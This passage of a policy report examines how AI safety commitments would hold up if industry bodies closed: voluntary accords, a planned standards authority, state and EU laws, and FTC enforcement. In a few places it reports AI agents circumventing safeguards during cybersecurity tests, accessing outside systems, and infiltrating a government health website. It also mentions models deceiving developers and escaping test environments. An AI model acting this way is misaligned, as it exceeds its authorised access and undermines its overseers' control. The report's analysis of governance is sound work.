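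Governments still refer to the Seoul commitments. A November 2026 declaration cited them as part of the groundwork for later cooperation. Such a citation keeps the text from being forgotten, but it does not renew anyone's promise or make anyone responsible for checking that it is kept.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the administration's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* gives the accord's subtitle as "A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities", while Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* omits "SI" from it.

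Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, including for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It should also make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent directors receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

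Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical opinion piece, counted 308 words in the accord and found no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignored it. None of the published accounts mentions an end date or a procedure for leaving.

The accord's signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. But they also promise to carry them out "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company therefore could not use a new law as a reason to abandon the accord, whereas the 2023 commitments were to end when similar regulation arrived.

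The companies agreed to the missing deadlines later, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, they were to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would put their internal controls into practice. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by then.

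AI Central argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the companies are in much the same position as Archie under the Comics Code, and would probably keep these practices without the accord. The later deadlines suggest that AI Central is only partly right, because companies that already had everything in place would not need until the end of the year to hire an auditor.

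If a future president took no interest in the accord, the auditors would still have their contracts and the board committees would still exist. Unlike the checks in the storage example, these would not all stop when the sponsor left, because each company runs and pays for its own. But any company's board could dissolve its safety committee, or replace a demanding auditor with an easier one, without anyone else's consent. The auditor reports to the committee, and the published accounts mention no duty to tell the public what it finds. The public could therefore lose the checks without noticing, much as comics readers did.

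The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The accord does not appear to give anyone the job of calling these meetings. The meetings also carry an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" the development of AI. A president's encouragement does not by itself exempt an agreement among competitors from antitrust law, and the companies may become more cautious about meeting if that encouragement ends.

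### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a broader statement in Paris. The text appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk. They also promised to build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training.

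It is not quite certain who signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, while BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, counted six countries and ten companies. Some governments may have joined after BetaKit's count, since the declaration is open to new endorsements, but that would not explain why the Dutch list has one fewer company. The declaration has no secretariat to keep a single list of signatories. This matters little in the first week, but it will be more of a problem in five years, when someone wants to know whether a company ever signed or has since dropped out.

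The declaration relies on national authorities rather than a new monitor. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that these authorities have "established or recognized", under the authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This is a sensible choice for continuity, because a regulator with its own budget and legal powers doesn't close when a summit's organisers move on. However, in a country whose authorities have neither written nor recognised any standards, a company could keep this part of the declaration without doing anything.

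The signatories have not yet said which body will do some of the promised work. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them, but do not say who will host or pay for it. They promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting serious incidents. They name an existing international network of AI measurement bodies as one that could make evaluations easier to compare, but do not assign it any of these tasks.

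The signatories overlap with the other arrangements in a patchy way:

| Company | Forum's board | White House Accord | Paris declaration | Planning the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
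| Nvidia and xAI | No | Yes | No | No |

If one arrangement failed, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have been most willing to sign, would still have made similar promises elsewhere. Amazon would have no commitments left from this group of arrangements if the forum closed, nor would Nvidia and xAI if the accord lapsed.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been holding working-group meetings on a safety standards body since July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would welcome a federal framework, but that the main developers had to set up their own body even without government support. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

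Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. The authority was still a plan with a tentative name. Its working group was considering possible chief executives, some of whom had not yet been approached.

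*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The comparison is only partly apt, because American law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. A broker therefore can't escape FINRA's rules by resigning and carrying on as before, and FINRA does not have to persuade its members each year that the fee is worth paying. The AI companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Without such backing, the new authority would do the same work as FINRA but have no more hold over its members than a trade association has. Stan adds that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

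李 describes the proposed tasks more fully in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on The Information's report. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also clarify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.

That last task would make the authority a partial successor to the White House of 2023 and the hosts of the Seoul summit. It could define, for example, adequate testing before release, which the earlier promises left largely to each company. But its interpretation would not automatically bind companies that made those promises to someone else. They would have to agree to it, just as British publishers had to sign up to IPSO.

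Members of the working group disagree about whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Some members think CAISI may not have the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they want additional tests. The two bodies' tests could then overlap, and nobody has settled how they would divide the work.

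Some overlap would be useful if either body failed. If the authority closed, CAISI would still have people who knew how to test a frontier model, and if the government cut CAISI's budget, the authority could continue. But the government might treat industry testing as a reason to spend less on its own. That would again leave one tester, which would depend on money from the companies whose models it tested.

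The other dispute is over which developers the authority's standards would cover. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. They might fall under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority would decide which models needed evaluation, and the founders had not settled how membership would work.

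Critics in the industry fear that this would let three leading companies raise the cost of competing with them. A large developer can spread the cost of an audit over a huge business, but a small one that publishes its model for free cannot. But if the standards left out open models, a developer could avoid them by releasing its model openly. Gaps in coverage also weakened Australia's voluntary franchising code.

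The authority would have more influence over companies outside it if customers or insurers asked for an audit by a certified auditor. Under the accord, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are already supposed to work with an external auditor, so they might choose one the authority had certified without joining it. This could spread the standards well beyond the three founders. It would also make the accord depend on the authority, because if the authority closed, nobody could renew an auditor's certificate or withdraw it from a bad one. Auditors might go on displaying their certificates, as publishers did with the Comics Code's seal.

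Incident reporting would be harder to continue than using testing standards. Other people can use a published standard after its author has gone, but someone has to read incident reports, compare them and warn companies that may have the same problem. If developers sent their reports only to the authority, this work would stop the day the authority closed. Developers could reduce the risk by also sending copies to a public agency from the start.

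The authority might also weaken the Frontier Model Forum, which already writes guidance on testing and outside assessment. All three of the authority's planners founded the forum. If they move that work to the new body, the forum may find it hard to explain to Microsoft, Amazon and Meta what they are still paying for. Someone who had been involved in the forum's work doubted that a new organisation would solve the underlying problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to worries about risk.

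The authority's standards could outlast it through the Paris declaration. If the British or French authorities formally recognised the standards, the companies that signed the declaration would have promised to comply with them under official oversight, and that promise would not depend on the authority's survival. Google, which is helping to plan the authority, has not signed.

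## Laws and company policies that would outlast an AI industry body

If the Frontier Model Forum closed and the planned Standards Authority never opened, the largest AI developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, because some US states now require it. But these states let each company decide most of what its framework says, so a developer can weaken its commitments and still obey the law.

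### What three American states require

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), builds on the large developers' existing practice of publishing safety frameworks. In its opening findings, lawmakers called this an industry best practice but said that not every developer reported enough to protect the public.

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks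 from its internal use of its models.

A developer must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts as a critical safety incident only if it injures or kills somebody or causes a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count without any injury, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had circumvented safeguards during cybersecurity tests and accessed outside computer systems. It isn't clear that SB 53 would require a developer to report a similar incident in which nobody was hurt.

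Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. Several violations would cost more, but the fines alone would hardly affect a decision about a major model. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, which gives the state a source of information that doesn't depend on an industry body.

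New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, in effect every major developer in the world. DLA Piper (2026) compares their penalties and whistleblower protections, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares their rules on audits.

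| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes, much like California's |

Members of the public can't sue under the Illinois or New York law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This means no outside group can bring a claim against a company as the unions could in Bangladesh. If the attorney general is busy or uninterested, a company that breaks its framework may face no legal consequences.

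The Illinois audits come closest to replacing an industry monitor. Auditors must have shown expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. A summary and a redacted report go to the public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Illinois still lets developers choose and pay their auditors, but outsiders will be able to see if a report is missing.

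### Europe's law and the proposals elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can sign an official code of practice and use it to show that they comply. Those that refuse to sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the code, so it would still have an administrator if an industry association closed.

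The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, so a European fine could matter even to a company that a Californian fine would barely affect.

Australia has a proposal but no draft law. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would require frontier developers to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, when it would start or how large the penalties would be. On the day of the announcement, the government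 also released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated an Australian government health website.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a US federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, review each large developer regularly and report any imminent severe risk within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge to halt it. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it but gave the department too little money to run it, the public could have less protection than the states provide now.

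Congress had passed none of the competing proposals by the end of November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports an objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. The laws in California and Illinois avoid much of this problem by placing their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. However, those duties don't protect the customers of a start-up whose model is as dangerous as a large company's.

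### What a company may still change

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework but sets no minimum for how strict the framework must be. Suppose a company promises to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release. If it releases a model after ten days, it has broken its own framework, and the attorney general can sue. But the company can first shorten the testing period in its framework to ten days and then release the model. It has to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Illinois has the same requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

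California's law gives nobody the power to reject the justification. The company could write that its competitors test for only ten days, and that would apparently be enough. Under the 30-day limit, the public may also learn of the change after the model is on sale. Still, a developer may hesitate to make a change if it has to explain it publicly. The members of the Network Advertising Initiative had no such duty when they left the code.

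A company may also have safety policies beyond the framework that the law requires. It may not have to publish a justification for abandoning one of those, but it still can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

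Anthropic could end the commitment because it had written the policy and nobody else had a right to enforce it. No industry body had closed, and the company was growing quickly. A sponsoring body might have objected or removed Anthropic from a list of signatories, but the Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have done anything like that to any member.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful developers carried on. The pausing company would lose influence over the technology, and the dangerous models would arrive anyway. This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral pledge, and it resembles the free-rider problem in other industries.

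The objection is that the new policy gives up the pledge in a close race, when it would have mattered most. Competitors were already close when Anthropic made the promise, so it should have foreseen the pressure. A company that revises a commitment when it becomes hard to keep also gives the public less reason to believe its other commitments. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and asked other developers to match it, though it had no way to make them agree.

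Amodei confirmed in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited their own voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules. So a practice can survive, at least for a while, after a company withdraws the promise behind it. But Anthropic decided when to stop and when to resume, and six weeks is short compared with an open-ended pause until safeguards are ready.

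Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block training or releases, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A legal duty would remove the competitive reason for dropping the pledge, but only if it also covered rivals abroad or those rivals were too far behind to matter.

### Whether the FTC could enforce the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 has no enforcement procedure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes an argument that the FTC could still enforce it because the companies made their commitments publicly. A company that promised its customers outside audits and then had none might have broken the federal ban on deceptive practices.

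For this to work, the commitment has to be a claim that could influence customers. The accord's text helps because it describes each company's responsibility to develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", according to The Western Journal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. These statements would make it awkward for a signatory to argue later that it never expected anyone to rely on the promise.

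Some of the promises are easy to check, such as having an outside auditor or a board committee. The promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to enforce. Cato asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. A company that had hired an auditor and followed its advice would have a strong defence even if its controls later failed. The FTC would probably succeed only against a company that had done almost nothing or had lied about what it did.

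The remedies are also weak at first. For a first deception, the FTC generally obtains an order that forbids the company to do it again, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. The order against the advertising agency WPP runs for ten years and requires an outside monitor for five. A similar order against an AI developer could still replace some of the checking that an industry body would have done, but only after the developer had broken its promise.

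Cato worries instead that the government could punish companies too freely. The accord does not define the government's role, so an administration might use export controls or other sanctions against a company it disliked and cite the accord as its reason. It seems at least as likely that the government would punish companies too rarely. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a sign that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation. An FTC whose leaders share that view may bring no cases.

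The FTC can't use the accord against companies that never signed it, such as Amazon and Microsoft. A signatory could also withdraw publicly, which would end most of its exposure for future conduct.

California may have a better tool than the FTC does. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have the accord's controls in place could owe up to $1 million for a first violation. California's attorney general could sue even if the White House had lost interest in the accord.

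### California's rules for outside verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, and neither includes a provision for an auditor going out of business.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists what those procedures must consider, including poor work, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing records and lapses in cybersecurity. Closure and insolvency are not on the list. The law also has no rule on who would finish an audit or keep the files if a verifier closed or lost its designation.

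The agency could add such rules when it writes the procedures. It will also get some warning of trouble, because each verifier must submit a yearly report that covers funding changes relevant to its independence. But a verifier could still run out of money a few months after submitting a satisfactory report.

An earlier version of the bill would have made closure much more disruptive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the state would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, that could certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. A developer could therefore have lost this legal defence when its certifier closed. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it, and no developer has to hire a verifier.

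The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Before removing an auditor from the register, the state must give it written notice and a chance to correct the problem. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must keep the documents supporting their findings for at least ten years. This rule is useful while the auditor exists, but the law doesn't specify who would take the documents if the auditor dissolved before the ten years ended.

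### If the Standards Authority closed in its third year

Suppose the Standards Authority opens in January 2027 with six members and spends $24 million a year, half of it on testing models. In 2029 somebody sues it, two members leave, and it closes in September, though the state laws stay in force. When it closes, it is collecting incident reports, certifying auditors and investigating three members for possible breaches of its rules. It has also published testing standards and holds confidential test results from its members' models.

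The standards would remain in use for some time and would still bind some companies. California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If a company has written the authority's testing standard into its framework, California can enforce the standard until the company changes the framework, and an Illinois auditor can check whether the company follows it. A company that accepted the standard only in its membership contract would be free to ignore it.

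After the authority closed, nobody would have the job of updating its code, a serious problem because AI models change so quickly. The founders could prevent this by giving the copyright to a separate committee with its own income. The Editors' Code had a separate committee, which outlasted the old press regulator. A small technical staff for the committee might cost $1 million a year. The authority would also have to give up some control over its rules, and the committee would need enough access to confidential test results to know which rules no longer worked.

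Incident reports would be harder to replace. Developers would still have to report critical safety incidents to California, but most near misses wouldn't meet the definition. California also keeps the reports confidential. It can share them with other government bodies and publishes an anonymous yearly summary, but the law doesn't provide for warning other developers. If one company found that its agents could escape a common type of test environment, its competitors might not hear about it until they had the same problem.

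Members of the authority could agree at the start on a successor, either the Frontier Model Forum or CAISI, the government's testing centre, to receive reports from the day the authority closed. The Forum was able to take over the AI Safety Fund quickly partly because it already knew the work. The successor would need trained staff and a secure system before the authority closed, so it would probably want a yearly payment. Members might also report less if they knew a government agency could one day read everything. And a successor named in 2027 may be short of money by 2029, so the agreement should name a second choice.

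Illinois would still require yearly audits after the authority closed. Auditors would have to prove their expertise in some other way, but they would not need the authority's certificate unless the state had chosen to rely on it. California's register would still list auditors, but registration is not an endorsement, so customers could not use it to tell a good auditor from a bad one. An auditor must update its entry within 90 days of making a relevant change, but it might argue that its certifier's closure was not a change it had made.

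Certificates should expire after a year, so that auditors could not display them indefinitely, as BBBOnline's former customers did with its name. The authority should also have to give six months' notice before closing, so that auditors have time to find another certifier and developers have time to finish an audit or change auditors. The Public Oversight Board stayed open for more than three months after it voted to dissolve, while Australia's franchising council closed 25 days after its chairman resigned. The cost of a notice period is mostly salaries, and some of the best staff will leave early even so.

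The authority would need money to operate during a notice period. If it stopped testing models when it announced its closure but did everything else for another six months, it would need $6 million. Six members could build that reserve in two years by each paying $500,000 a year above an average fee of $4 million. The British press and fundraising bodies managed without a special fund, but a body in GARM's position would need one. The founders would need to hold the reserve in a separate trust, since a lawsuit that closed the authority might otherwise use it up. They would also have to accept that the money might sit unused for decades.

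The confidential files would be the most dangerous thing the authority left behind, because they might include methods for getting around the safeguards of models that millions of people use. The authority's promise of secrecy would give little protection after it dissolved, because nobody could sue it. If it had carried out audits under California law, it would have had to keep the related records for ten years, but it could not do so once dissolved. That rule would not cover the authority's own files if it had only certified other auditors.

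A survival clause could require whoever receives the files to protect them for a fixed period and then delete them. The EU–US Privacy Shield had a comparable rule for companies that left the scheme. The clause should bind a named custodian, such as a specialist archive, and give each developer the right to sue that custodian. The custodian would want to be paid for years of secure storage and insurance. Deleting everything on the closing date would be cheaper, but investigators might then lose evidence of what a developer knew about a model that later caused harm.

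The three open investigations would stop unless somebody had the right to continue them. Stan reports that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out, so they may rest entirely on contracts with members. California's attorney general could pursue a member if the conduct under investigation had also broken the member's published framework. But she would need to know about the conduct, and the evidence might be in files that the custodian has promised to keep secret. The survival clause should therefore let the custodian give evidence to a regulator.

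The membership contract could also send a case to an independent arbitrator if the authority had not ruled on it within, say, ninety days, for any reason. The Bangladesh Accord lacked such a rule, and two brands used the gap to contest the unions' right to arbitration. An arbitrator might cost several hundred thousand dollars per case. Some companies may also refuse to join if an outsider can rule against them, although the other members could take that as some evidence of how seriously those companies took the rules.

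The founders still have time to agree on all this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices made at this stage would determine whether such a body was viable. The founders can agree on provisions for closure more easily before the authority opens, because nobody yet knows which member will want to leave first.

These laws and policies would become more important if Congress made the authority's tests compulsory. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body, funded by developers but with a majority of independent board members. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the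 United States. If the body then closed, developers could not sell new models there unless the government stopped enforcing the requirement.

Congress could avoid this by naming a public agency as the fallback tester. SB 53 already has a similar fallback for incident reports. California may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, but if the federal rule becomes weaker, the state must withdraw that permission and developers must report to California again.
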